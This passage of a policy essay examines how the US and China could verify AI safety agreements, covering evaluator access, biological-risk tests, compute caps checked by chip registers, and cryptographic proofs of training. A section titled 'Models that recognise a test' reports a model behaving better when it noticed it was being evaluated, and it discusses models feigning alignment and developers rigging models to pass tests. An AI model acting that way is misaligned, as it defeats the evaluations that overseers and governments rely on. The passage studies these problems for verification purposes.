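Anthropic also chose its own evaluator. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it has since proposed a legal framework that would partly correct this, with a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the commitment to embedded evaluators but thinks the companies have not delivered all the access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property. A company that hesitates to show its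 model's design to six Americans under contract is even less likely to show it to Chinese officials.

| Proposal | Who gets access | At what stage | Who could stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheehan | Nobody; officials and experts compare methods | Any | Each government, under its own law |
| Wagman | Unsettled, perhaps embedded evaluators | Before a model reaches a dangerous ability | Each side, at triggers agreed in advance |
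| Amodei | Independent evaluators inside the company | During training and afterwards | The company, or a government with the legal power |

Wagman notes that evaluators inside a company don't solve the problem of trust between rivals, since Beijing would have no particular reason to believe METR. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose to address this by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies in both countries. They argue that a slowdown agreement could rely on auditors now, without waiting for futuristic monitoring technology. Such access would greatly raise p, the chance of detection, but Coe and Vaynman's argument about inspection suggests that both governments would refuse it.

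### What rivals have shared before

Twelve researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere looked for a less intrusive approach in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum. They start with lessons from past cooperation, then examine how to turn a broad goal into concrete, checkable claims. They discuss three complementary verification methods. Oversight-based verification relies on people, such as inspectors and auditors, while the proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches can draw on cryptography and on monitoring of computing equipment. The researchers caution that the methods differ in maturity and that any practical arrangement needs more research, testing and contact with officials and companies.

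The Cold War offers a good example of a checkable claim. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States later accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, but American scientists had to estimate the size of Soviet explosions from distant tremors, and the same explosion produces stronger tremors in some kinds of rock than in others. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. This gave them a common basis for their estimates, and the treaty came into force two years later.

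*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites that experiment and two other precedents. In the early 1960s American officials shared the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, which were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The Open Skies Treaty let members fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft first. Countries can easily end such access, as the United States did by leaving the treaty in 2020 and Russia did in 2021.

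Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers of working with a rival on AI. Joint research could make everyone's models more capable, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or let the rival do damage, for instance by hiding a flaw in jointly written software. Of the four areas of work they assess for these dangers, research on verification methods and writing common procedures look safer to them than sharing computing infrastructure or evaluating models together.

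Evaluation is risky partly because a good tester has to get the best possible performance out of a model, and the techniques for doing so can be useful to anyone. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which began as a way to get better answers and is now part of how some models normally work. A precise score for a dangerous ability can also guide someone trying to build that ability.

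This puts them somewhat at odds with Sheehan, who thinks that sharing ways to test for dangerous abilities, including the ability to discover new pathogens, would be among the most valuable results of the dialogue. He accepts that the line between safety and capability is thin. His rule of thumb is that a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable should be shared even with an adversary. But nobody can measure safety and capability that precisely, and a mistake in biology could do great harm. The two positions are compatible if the governments share the rules of a test (how many people take part, how long they have, what counts as success) and keep the questions and techniques secret.

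### A biological claim from start to finish

Almost every government could agree to the goal that no model with dangerous biological ability is released without safeguards. But none could check whether the goal was being met, because "dangerous", "released" and "safeguards" could each mean many things.

"Released" is the easiest term to define. A model could count as released once its developer publishes the weights or lets anyone other than its own staff and registered testers use it. This definition doesn't cover secret use inside the company, where a breach would be very hard to detect.

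Testers need a threshold for calling a model "dangerous." Most experts worry less about a model that helps professional virologists than about one that helps beginners do what only professionals could do before. Testers could therefore give two groups of people with basic biology training harmless laboratory tasks that require skills similar to those used in dangerous work. One group would use the model and the internet, and the other only the internet. A model would cross the threshold if it raised the success rate by, say, 20 percentage points.

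A trial like this needs many participants. If 40 per cent of the first group succeeded and 20 per cent of the second, testers would need about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of distinguishing the difference from luck. With 20 in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 28 percentage points either way, and each government could interpret the result as it liked.

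The choice of test also matters because written and practical tests can give different results. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio helped to create, covers problems that arise in laboratory work. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 44 per cent on it, twice the average of expert virologists answering questions in their own fields. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial with 153 beginners in which those with access to AI models were no more likely to complete the core laboratory tasks than those with only the internet. The models in both studies are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that a government could pass or fail the same model by choosing its test.

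The two governments could use the written test to screen models, since it takes hours instead of months. A model that scored below an agreed mark would need no further testing. A model that scored above it would be treated as dangerous unless a practical trial showed otherwise. Most new frontier models would probably score above the mark, and the governments would then be debating those models' safeguards.

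For a closed model, testers could use an ordinary account to ask for hazardous help in many disguised forms. If 300 randomly chosen attempts all fail, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such attempts would succeed. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent would require about 3,000 attempts, all of them failing. Real attackers don't choose at random, so testers would also need time to search for the best attack. An open-weight model would need a retraining test like the one for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because anyone who downloads it can remove its refusals.

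This makes the claim much harder for China to meet than it looks. An American company could meet it with a better filter, but a Chinese company that publishes its weights might have to remove the knowledge from the model or keep the weights private.

Each country would probably insist on testing its own companies' models. In the United States, CAISSI could run these tests if it had more money and the companies agreed. SecureBio is already reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, but it has only the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access and needs the company's approval to publish. China has some expertise too. Researchers at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models for biological and chemical risks in 2025. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* reports that officials from the CAC and the national planning commission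 have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. But China's experts still work at different institutions from the ones with the power to demand access.

To protect secrets, the model would stay on the developer's computers and the national tester would keep the hazardous questions. The tester would send the other government only the model's name and version, the test rules it had used, and a result of pass, fail or inconclusive. It would withhold scores because a rival could use them to identify the model most worth stealing. The tester would also record a digital fingerprint of the model file. Anyone could compare that fingerprint with published weights, but for a closed model a foreign government couldn't tell whether the company had tested one version and released another. Cryptographic methods may eventually make that check possible.

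A rival's report that a model passed a safety test is still only an assurance. Observers from a third country, perhaps Singapore, could make it more believable by attending some tests chosen at random. Suppose a government tests 12 models in a year and rigs two of the tests. Observers who attended three tests would have about a 45 per cent chance of being present at a rigged one, and attending six would raise that to about 77 per cent. The chance of detection would be lower, because a clever fraud can fool a person in the room.

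If a model fails a safety test, someone has to stop its release. The CAC could refuse or suspend a public chatbot, but publishing weights may not clearly count as offering a service to the public, as Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. American officials have no law written for this. They could ask the developer to hold the model back, as they did with OpenAI in June, or send another letter like Lutnick's, which would rest on the same disputed reading of export law.

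| Role | United States today | China today |
|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold | CAISSI, as voluntary guidance | TC260, as guidance or a standard |
| Run the test | CAISSI or a non-profit, if the company agrees | Research institutes, if the company agrees |
| Hold back a closed model | Commerce Department, on disputed legal grounds | CAC, for public services |
| Recall published weights | Nobody | Nobody |
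| Check the other side's open-weight models | CAISSI | Research institutes |
| Check the other side's closed models before release | Nobody | Nobody |
| Settle a dispute | Nobody | Nobody |

Suppose China passes an open-weight model and American testers find that it gives dangerous help. They should first report the finding privately, because a public accusation would advertise the model to the people most likely to misuse it. The two sides' testers would then confirm that they used the same version, tools and time limits. If they still disagreed, both could test an older open-weight model they know well. A large difference in those results would suggest that their methods differ, rather than that one of them lied. The 1988 experiment served the same purpose for nuclear tests, and the two sides would be wise to make this comparison before a dispute arises.

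If that failed, a third country could give an opinion, but probably too late to keep the weights from spreading. The developer would therefore have to wait a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, after the test before publishing the weights, and give the other government's testers early access. Moonshot, still accused of distillation, would probably object. If Chinese testers doubted a passing result from an American test, they would have to rely on whatever access the American company allowed them.

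### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested. Evaluators saw signs of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. The model commented on being tested or refused to continue in about 13 per cent of cases, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, and generally behaved unusually well after it recognised a test. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to that recognition, its behaviour sometimes got worse but was still at least as good as that of earlier Claude models. The recognition therefore explained only part of its good results.

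That is a serious problem for claims about what a model would choose to do, such as whether it would deceive its developer. It matters less for the biological claim, because beginners asking for help with a laboratory task look much like ordinary users, and a separate filter that blocks hazardous answers doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Testers can also retrain a model to bring out abilities it may be holding back. None of this is certain to work. According to Infobae, Anthropic says outside evaluators must be able to spot when a test has failed because a model only pretended to share its developer's aims.

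The developer itself might cheat. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Researchers in West Virginia helped to expose this by driving the cars on ordinary roads. An AI company could similarly train a model to refuse the particular kinds of question that a national tester uses. The tester could respond by buying ordinary accounts, changing its questions often, and testing the product after release as well as before.

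### Beijing's objections to slowing down

Chinese officials object much more to pacing than to testing. Asked about Amodei's essay on 14 September, two days after it appeared, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that threat narratives and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. Zhao reads this as a response to Amodei's framing, not as a position on any particular mechanism. The newspaper Global Times was harsher, calling the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development" and preserve American dominance, as quoted by Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

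Amodei gave them grounds for this. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, and he wants to keep advanced chips from China while the companies slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he again combined cooperation on safety with "holding the line on export controls". To Beijing, that looks like an offer to freeze the race while the United States is ahead. He would reply that an American slowdown is safe only if China can't use the time to overtake. Both views are reasonable, and no test can settle the disagreement.

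Wagman's plan is less open to the objection. Its brake responds to dangerous abilities, so it would stop whichever country reached them first, probably the United States at present. Chinese companies could keep working until they reached the same point. This should make the plan more attractive in Beijing and less attractive in Washington. Romero reports that Trump has already rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins".

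Some Chinese experts want stricter testing for its own sake. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong calls for models to be rigorously tested before release to see whether they can write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge or deceive people. Dong also wants third parties to run tests that others can repeat, and says that stronger safeguards need not make a model less capable.

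The biological claim wouldn't require anyone to train more slowly, but it could stop Chinese companies from publishing their best model weights, which is how many of them win users abroad. American companies could still sell access to equally capable models behind a filter. Beijing could fairly ask for something in return. If it asked for chips, Sheehan would advise the American negotiators to walk away.

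## A cap on large training runs, checked by counting chips

Even if every new model passed the biological test, companies in both countries could go on training larger ones. A cap would limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that anyone may use to train one model. Training at the frontier takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count because, unlike algorithms, they are physical objects. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to check.

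Size is only a stand-in for danger, since a large model can be harmless and a small one harmful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that an ideal agreement might require international approval of the case for a model's safety, but that researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to work out such a rule.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

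The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian non-profit whose researchers think that AI much more capable than people could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by MIRI staff, contains a complete draft agreement in 15 articles. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards such systems, for decades if necessary. The researchers accept that no government is ready to sign it. The draft goes far beyond anything Trump and Xi have discussed, but it specifies who would inspect what, and when.

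| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The cap is low. DeepSeek used about three times as much computation to train its V3 model, released in December 2024, and the threshold in China's draft export rules is a hundred times the cap. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict how large a model has to be before it becomes dangerous.

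Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be kept in a declared building. (Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own that many.) Governments would have 120 days to find these chips and list them by serial number in a register, which they would update every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials certified their destruction. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory. If inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

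A government that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. The other country would have to open the site within 24 hours of approval, and foreign officials could watch the exits and search vehicles in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year.

The weak point is the approval, which requires consensus in a council whose only founding members are the United States and China, so the government under suspicion could block an inspection. Earlier treaties avoided this problem. Under the 2010 New START treaty, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year without a vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled their procedure, lets a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council objects. But no government has ever requested one, perhaps because the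 request amounts to a public accusation.

The draft also restricts research, because better methods would let companies build stronger models without exceeding the cap. The restrictions cover more efficient training of general-purpose models, ways to spread training over many small sites, and the design of faster AI chips. Officials would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for two intelligence services to follow. But they concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach unnoticed.

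If one government accused another of a breach, the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The council could then order closer monitoring, demand that the accused country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. These decisions also appear to need consensus, which would give the accused another veto. But any government with credible evidence could act without the council. It would start with measures such as trade restrictions and, as a last resort, could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and air strikes on data centres. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large chip clusters.

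These penalties are poorly suited to two nuclear powers. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, and a threat to bomb a Chinese data centre would be hard to believe because it could start a war. The draft has many penalties between those extremes, but the accused country could block most of them.

### How many chips a run needs

The number of chips in a training run depends on the size of the run, the speed of the chips and how long the developer is willing to wait:

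chips = training compute / (peak speed × utilisation × seconds)

A chip runs below its peak speed because it spends part of its time waiting for data. The share of peak speed it achieves is called utilisation. An H100 has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, it performs about 1.04 × 10^21 FLOP in 30 days, or 2.59 million seconds. A training run of 10^24 FLOP therefore needs about 960 chips for 30 days.

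At 2025 prices those chips would cost about $30 million. They would draw about 670 kilowatts before cooling, roughly as much as 550 American homes use on average. Six racks of Nvidia's later GB200 chips could do the same work, and any government could hide them because they would fit in a large room.

A developer that could spend longer on the run would need fewer chips, only about 80 if it took a year. The table assumes the same speed and utilisation, and adds Scher and colleagues' ratings of how useful three methods would be for finding a foreign cluster of each size.

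| Cluster (H100s) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Satellites | Power monitoring | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 289 days | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 5 years | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful |

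Scher and colleagues estimate two years for the smallest cluster because they assume higher utilisation and faster, less precise arithmetic. On either estimate, a cluster just below the registration limit would be too slow for most cheats.

Better algorithms would change that. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 960 chips today would need about 12 in four years, few enough that the developer would not have to register them. A developer that obeyed the cap would also be able to train a stronger model every year with the same 10^24 operations. The two governments would have to keep lowering the cap to hold ability steady, and would soon be regulating computers that ordinary businesses own.

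Progress may also come in jumps. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, although research is much harder to monitor.

A higher cap would be easier to check. A 30-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 96,000 H100s, which draw as much power as a small city and are very hard to hide from satellites. The nuclear powers faced the same choice in 1963, when they could not agree on inspections for underground tests. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes how they left those tests out of the treaty and banned the ones they could detect from a distance. A cap at 10^26 FLOP would follow that example, but it would permit models far larger than the ones Scher and colleagues want to stop.

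### What random checks can find

Once a country has declared its chips, inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1 per cent of the chips are doing forbidden work and a check always reveals it, 300 random checks have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99^300). The chance is about the same whether the country has 50,000 chips or 5 million.

A banned run may occupy much less than 1 per cent of a country's declared chips. In a country with a million declared H100s, a run on 960 chips would use about 0.1 per cent of the total. Three hundred checks would have only about a 25 per cent chance of finding one of those chips, and inspectors would need about 3,100 checks for a 95 per cent chance. The more chips a country owns, the more checks inspectors need to rule out a run of the same size.

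A developer could also cheat quickly, using 10,000 of those million chips to finish the run in three days. If inspectors spread 300 checks evenly over a month, only 30 would fall during the run, and the chance of catching it would drop to about 26 per cent. Inspectors could avoid this problem if each site kept a tamper-proof record of its work, because they could then check last month's computing as easily as today's.

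Real checks would also sometimes be wrong. If one in a hundred wrongly flagged a chip, 300 checks would produce about three false alarms in a fully compliant country. False alarms raise the detection rate that an agreement needs under the compliance condition, so inspectors would want a second, slower test before accusing anyone.

### Chips that nobody declared

Random checks give no information about chips that are missing from the register. Those chips have to leave a trace somewhere else.

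Supply records are the best place to start counting chips. Scher and colleagues point out that Nvidia designs most AI chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Choussat and Khoja argue that the two governments could add up these suppliers' sales and compare the total with what each country declared.

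This would reveal a large theft but could easily miss a small one. If suppliers had shipped 5 million chips and 1 per cent of the records were wrong, ordinary mistakes could account for 50,000 missing chips, enough for about 50 banned runs at once. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem. A large plant that reprocesses used fuel may handle eight tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1 per cent measurement error is 80 kilograms, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms as enough for a bomb.

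The existing stock of chips is an even bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for about 100 banned runs at once. China also makes some AI chips of its own, for which the American side would have to rely on Chinese factory records.

Power use and satellite images can reveal a large data centre without relying on anyone's honesty, because a site with more than 10,000 chips usually has its own substation and gives off a lot of heat. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting other heavy users of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody has converted them into data centres. But a thousand chips use less power than many factories, and a military base could hide them from both methods.

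The remaining way to detect a secret project is through the people it needs to install the cooling, repair the servers and write the code. Any of them might talk to a foreign intelligence service or report the project openly. The draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum. The table rates whistleblowers as very useful at every size, but this assumes that many people working on the project fear the technology. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project to Americans would risk prison or worse, and asylum helps only those who can leave the country.

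Several weak methods can together have a good chance of exposing a hidden cluster. If four methods each had a 30 per cent chance and failed independently, the combined chance would be 76 per cent. In practice they would tend to fail together, since an underground hall with its own generator would defeat both satellites and power monitoring. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by how much access the suspected country has to grant. Those that need little or no access are the hardest to refuse, but also the least able to find a small site.

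### Recording and proving what chips do

A registered chip could still be used for forbidden work. Inspectors in a data centre can't tell by looking whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Shih and colleagues discuss infrastructure-based and proof-based methods meant to distinguish the two uses.

Infrastructure-based verification relies on equipment in or around the data centre. Sensors can record power use, heat and the flow of data between chips. Data flow helps distinguish training from running a finished model, because chips that train a large model together have to exchange far more data. Inspectors could also replace the fast cables between groups of chips with slow ones, which would make large-scale training impractical, and then check from time to time that nobody had changed them back.

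Two trends make this check less reliable. Companies are getting better at training over slow connections. Also, in much of today's training, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, and most of the computing for that looks like ordinary use.

Proof-based verification asks the operator to show that a declared computation really took place. One version works like this:

1. Before training, the operator gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of its code and data. It can't change either of them later without changing the fingerprint.
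2. During training, it regularly saves a copy of the model and records a fingerprint of each copy.
3. The inspectors choose one stretch of the training at random.
4. A computer that both sides trust repeats that stretch and checks that it ends with the same model.

If the operator used some of the chips for other work, the declared training would not account for all of the chips' time. The method therefore works best with sensors that record how busy the chips were.

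Repeating the work requires access to the code, the data and the model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from Oxford, proposes protecting these in a special data centre. Both governments would examine its hardware and software, and each could then send encrypted material there. The centre would release only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether a run had stayed below the cap. Ordinary data centres would need purpose-built devices to record their work.

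Each side would suspect the other of tampering with those devices. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a draft proposal for a system in which every layer is meant to work without either side having to rely on the other. One method, which nuclear specialists have long suggested, is for the two sides to build many identical devices. One side picks at random which to install, and the other takes apart some of the rest to look for hidden changes.

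Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could not verify rules about data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. This conclusion rests on pessimistic assumptions, including that companies will be able to train across distant sites with little loss. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules for AI in weapons, even after five years.

| Method | What it records | What it can show | What stays secret | Maturity |
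|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and slow cables | Power, heat, data flow | Whether chips could be training together | Code, data and model | Parts available now, but unproven against a determined state |
| Security features on the chip | A signed log of the chip's work | Where a chip is and roughly what it has done | Code, data and model | Two to five years for a version that could resist a state |
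| Repeating random samples | Fingerprints and saved copies | That declared work took place | Everything, if the trusted data centre is secure | Pilots on small sets of machines |
| Cryptographic proof | The proof itself | That a computation followed agreed rules | Code, data and model | Small models only |

### What the prototypes have shown

The experiments so far are much smaller than the problem. In *DiFR* (2025), Adam Karvonen and colleagues tested a way to check which model a company is running. Two honest runs of the same model often give slightly different answers because of rounding, so a simple comparison would raise many false alarms. The researchers instead fixed the random choices that a model makes as it writes, then measured how far each word departed from what a trusted copy would have written. Given about 300 words or word fragments from both the declared model and a compressed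 version, the method ranked the compressed one as more suspicious over 99.9 per cent of the time. The company had no extra work to do, but the checker had to run the model again.

That result is encouraging for a rule about which models a data centre may run, but less relevant to a cap on training. The test also used simple deviations, such as compression and simulated bugs, whereas a government that wanted to deceive inspectors would try more sophisticated ones.

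The British engineering company Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It combines this method with devices that copy the traffic on a data centre's network. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also describes a test site that the startup Lucid Computing runs on H100 servers. There, a government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the monitoring, and publishes both failures and successes. This is the right design, because a monitoring system deserves little confidence if only its inventors have attacked it. Amodo gives no error rates or costs for either project, and it has an interest in seeing the field grow.

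Cryptographic proofs would be the most elegant solution, since nobody would have to repeat the training or see its secrets, but they are extremely slow. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 280,000 times as many parameters, and training takes many thousands of steps. The technique has become faster since, but it would have to become enormously faster still to cover a frontier model.

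### Smuggled chips and rented computers

The two governments' existing disputes over chips show how a register would work when they disagree. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) reports that American prosecutors have charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server company Super Micro Computer, with helping to send servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, a White House official accused the company of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand. The Chinese government rejected such allegations, and Moonshot has not responded.

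With a register, inspectors could go to the building in Thailand, read the serial numbers and ask to see the customer records. But Thailand would have to agree, so a deal between Washington and Beijing would not be enough. The register also would not settle whether Moonshot had broken the law. American officials had previously advised that a company that rents out computing power is not exporting, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

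The Commerce Department has since changed its position. In November, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) released a rule to stop companies from getting around export controls by renting chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the rule's effective date as 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The Treasury also leads the AI talks with China.

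Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the limit counts linked data centres as one. An H100 counts for 15,840 units, so the limit is about 758 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would take about 38 days to perform 10^24 operations. The limit is therefore very close to the size of cluster that American officials would have to find under MIRI's cap.

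The rule limits how much computing a company can use at one time but not its total use. A Chinese developer that rented 750 chips for a year could perform more than nine times as many operations as MIRI's draft allows for one model. It could also rent chips at several unconnected sites, although it would have trouble combining them for a single run.

Private companies have to do most of the checking. If a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, American officials will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This is a clever way to obtain evidence abroad without sending inspectors, because it gives companies that want Nvidia's chips a strong reason to answer. It works less well on a customer that uses a respectable front company.

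Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences for these chips, though American companies operating there are exempt if they file reports. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These records would be among the most useful to inspectors checking a training cap.

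But a Chinese official has little reason to welcome any of this as a first step towards mutual verification. Washington receives records about Chinese customers, but Beijing receives no comparable records about American data centres. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote before the September summit that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that its safety rules were equally effective for its own companies.

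### Why counting chips would not settle the distillation dispute

The American accusation in September that six Chinese companies had copied American models is even harder to check, because distillation needs very little computing. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each word or piece of a word. Suppose a company collects a million answers of 1,000 words each from an American model and uses them to train a model that uses 30 billion parameters at a time. The training would take about 1.8 × 10^20 operations, less than a fiftieth of the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft.

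The best evidence is in the American companies' own logs, which record who asked what. But the customers may have used false names and foreign addresses, and a Chinese company could deny any connection to them. American companies would also hesitate to hand their logs to Chinese officials. A Chinese model that writes like Claude proves little, because anyone who collects web pages will pick up some of Claude's answers.

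Proof-based verification could help here. Moonshot could submit its training data and code to a jointly controlled data centre, which would check that they produced Kimi K3 and then search the data for answers that match the American logs. Both sides would keep their secrets. But first they would have to agree on how many matches counted as copying, and Moonshot would have to volunteer for a check that its American competitors did not face.

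The Straits Times notes that the two countries would need to define improper distillation and agree on how to gather evidence of it. They have done neither. Washington publishes accusations, Beijing calls them groundless, and no body that both accept can examine the evidence. MIRI's draft would create a technical body to do so, but the American and Chinese governments could each veto its decisions. For these disputes, a panel that could publish its findings without a vote might be more useful than a council that needs the accused government's consent to order sanctions.

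### Is verification impossible?

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, told Fox News in September that nobody could check whether China was keeping a promise about AI, whereas Soviet promises about nuclear weapons could be checked. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press.

If China agreed today to MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP on training runs, American officials would have no reliable way to find a thousand undeclared chips there. The country may have received hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips.

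But he is wrong to treat all promises as equally uncheckable. Satellites can already find data centres with 100,000 chips, so a promise not to build more would be fairly easy to monitor. Large sites can do large runs much faster than small sites can, so even this partial check would slow a cheat down.

Choussat and Khoja's plan to put auditors inside both countries' leading companies is a more direct answer to Sacks. The auditors could read code, internal messages and records of what the chips are doing. Choussat and Khoja respond to the objection that auditors would steal trade secrets by arguing that the secrets are already leaking through hacking, bribery and staff who change jobs.

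That reply overlooks how much more an inspector could learn than a spy, who has to find the right file and get it out unnoticed. An inspector with access to the whole code library could study it for months. And if the secrets were so easy to steal, Chinese companies would have little reason to go to the trouble of distillation, as the United States accuses them of doing. Still, the proposal shows that the obstacle is partly political. Governments could check a great deal now if they were willing to expose more, and better technology would reduce how much they had to expose.

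The Cold War comparison also weakens Sacks's argument. American and Soviet officials could not verify a ban on underground tests in 1963 either, but the United States had already begun funding research on detecting them, and later treaties relied on the results. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support similar research for AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. If Washington refuses because verification is impossible now, verification will probably still be impossible in five years.

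### Why the leader and the follower object to different things

The country that is ahead has more to lose from inspection. Suppose the United States is a year ahead, as Trump says, and inspectors accidentally reveal half of what China still has to learn. The American lead would shrink to six months, while American companies would learn little new from Chinese laboratories.

China has more to lose from the cap, because it would preserve American companies' lead. The United States also has more chips, and a limit on the size of each run would not stop it from using them to serve more customers. Yet Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the costs of their agreement. Officials in each country could therefore sincerely believe that the cap favoured the other.

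Inspection is also awkward for China because a register of serial numbers would show which Nvidia chips had entered the country illegally. American investigators could then trace each one to the dealer who sold it. Beijing would probably not agree without an amnesty for the chips it declared. Washington would then have to accept that years of smuggling had succeeded, in return for knowing where the chips were. That exchange might be worthwhile, but few members of Congress would want to defend it.

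The United States could offer to sell China more chips in exchange for inspections. Apart from the objections to trading chips for safety, Beijing would have to consider how long the offer would last. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing some chip exports to China case by case instead of presuming denial (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Ten months later it tightened the rules on rented chips. China could hardly build a national industry on a supply that an American official can cut off so quickly, and it could not take back what inspectors had already seen.

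Both governments might accept a smaller exchange of information. In the early stages of their plan, Scher and colleagues suggest that the two countries tell each other in confidence where their data centres are and how large they are, and give notice of major training runs. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed in 1988 to notify each other of long-range missile launches. If the list covered only sites with more than 10,000 chips, each side could compare it with its own satellite pictures and would have to reveal little that the other didn't already know. The list would not limit anyone's training, but a government that left out a site its rival had already photographed would have to explain the omission.
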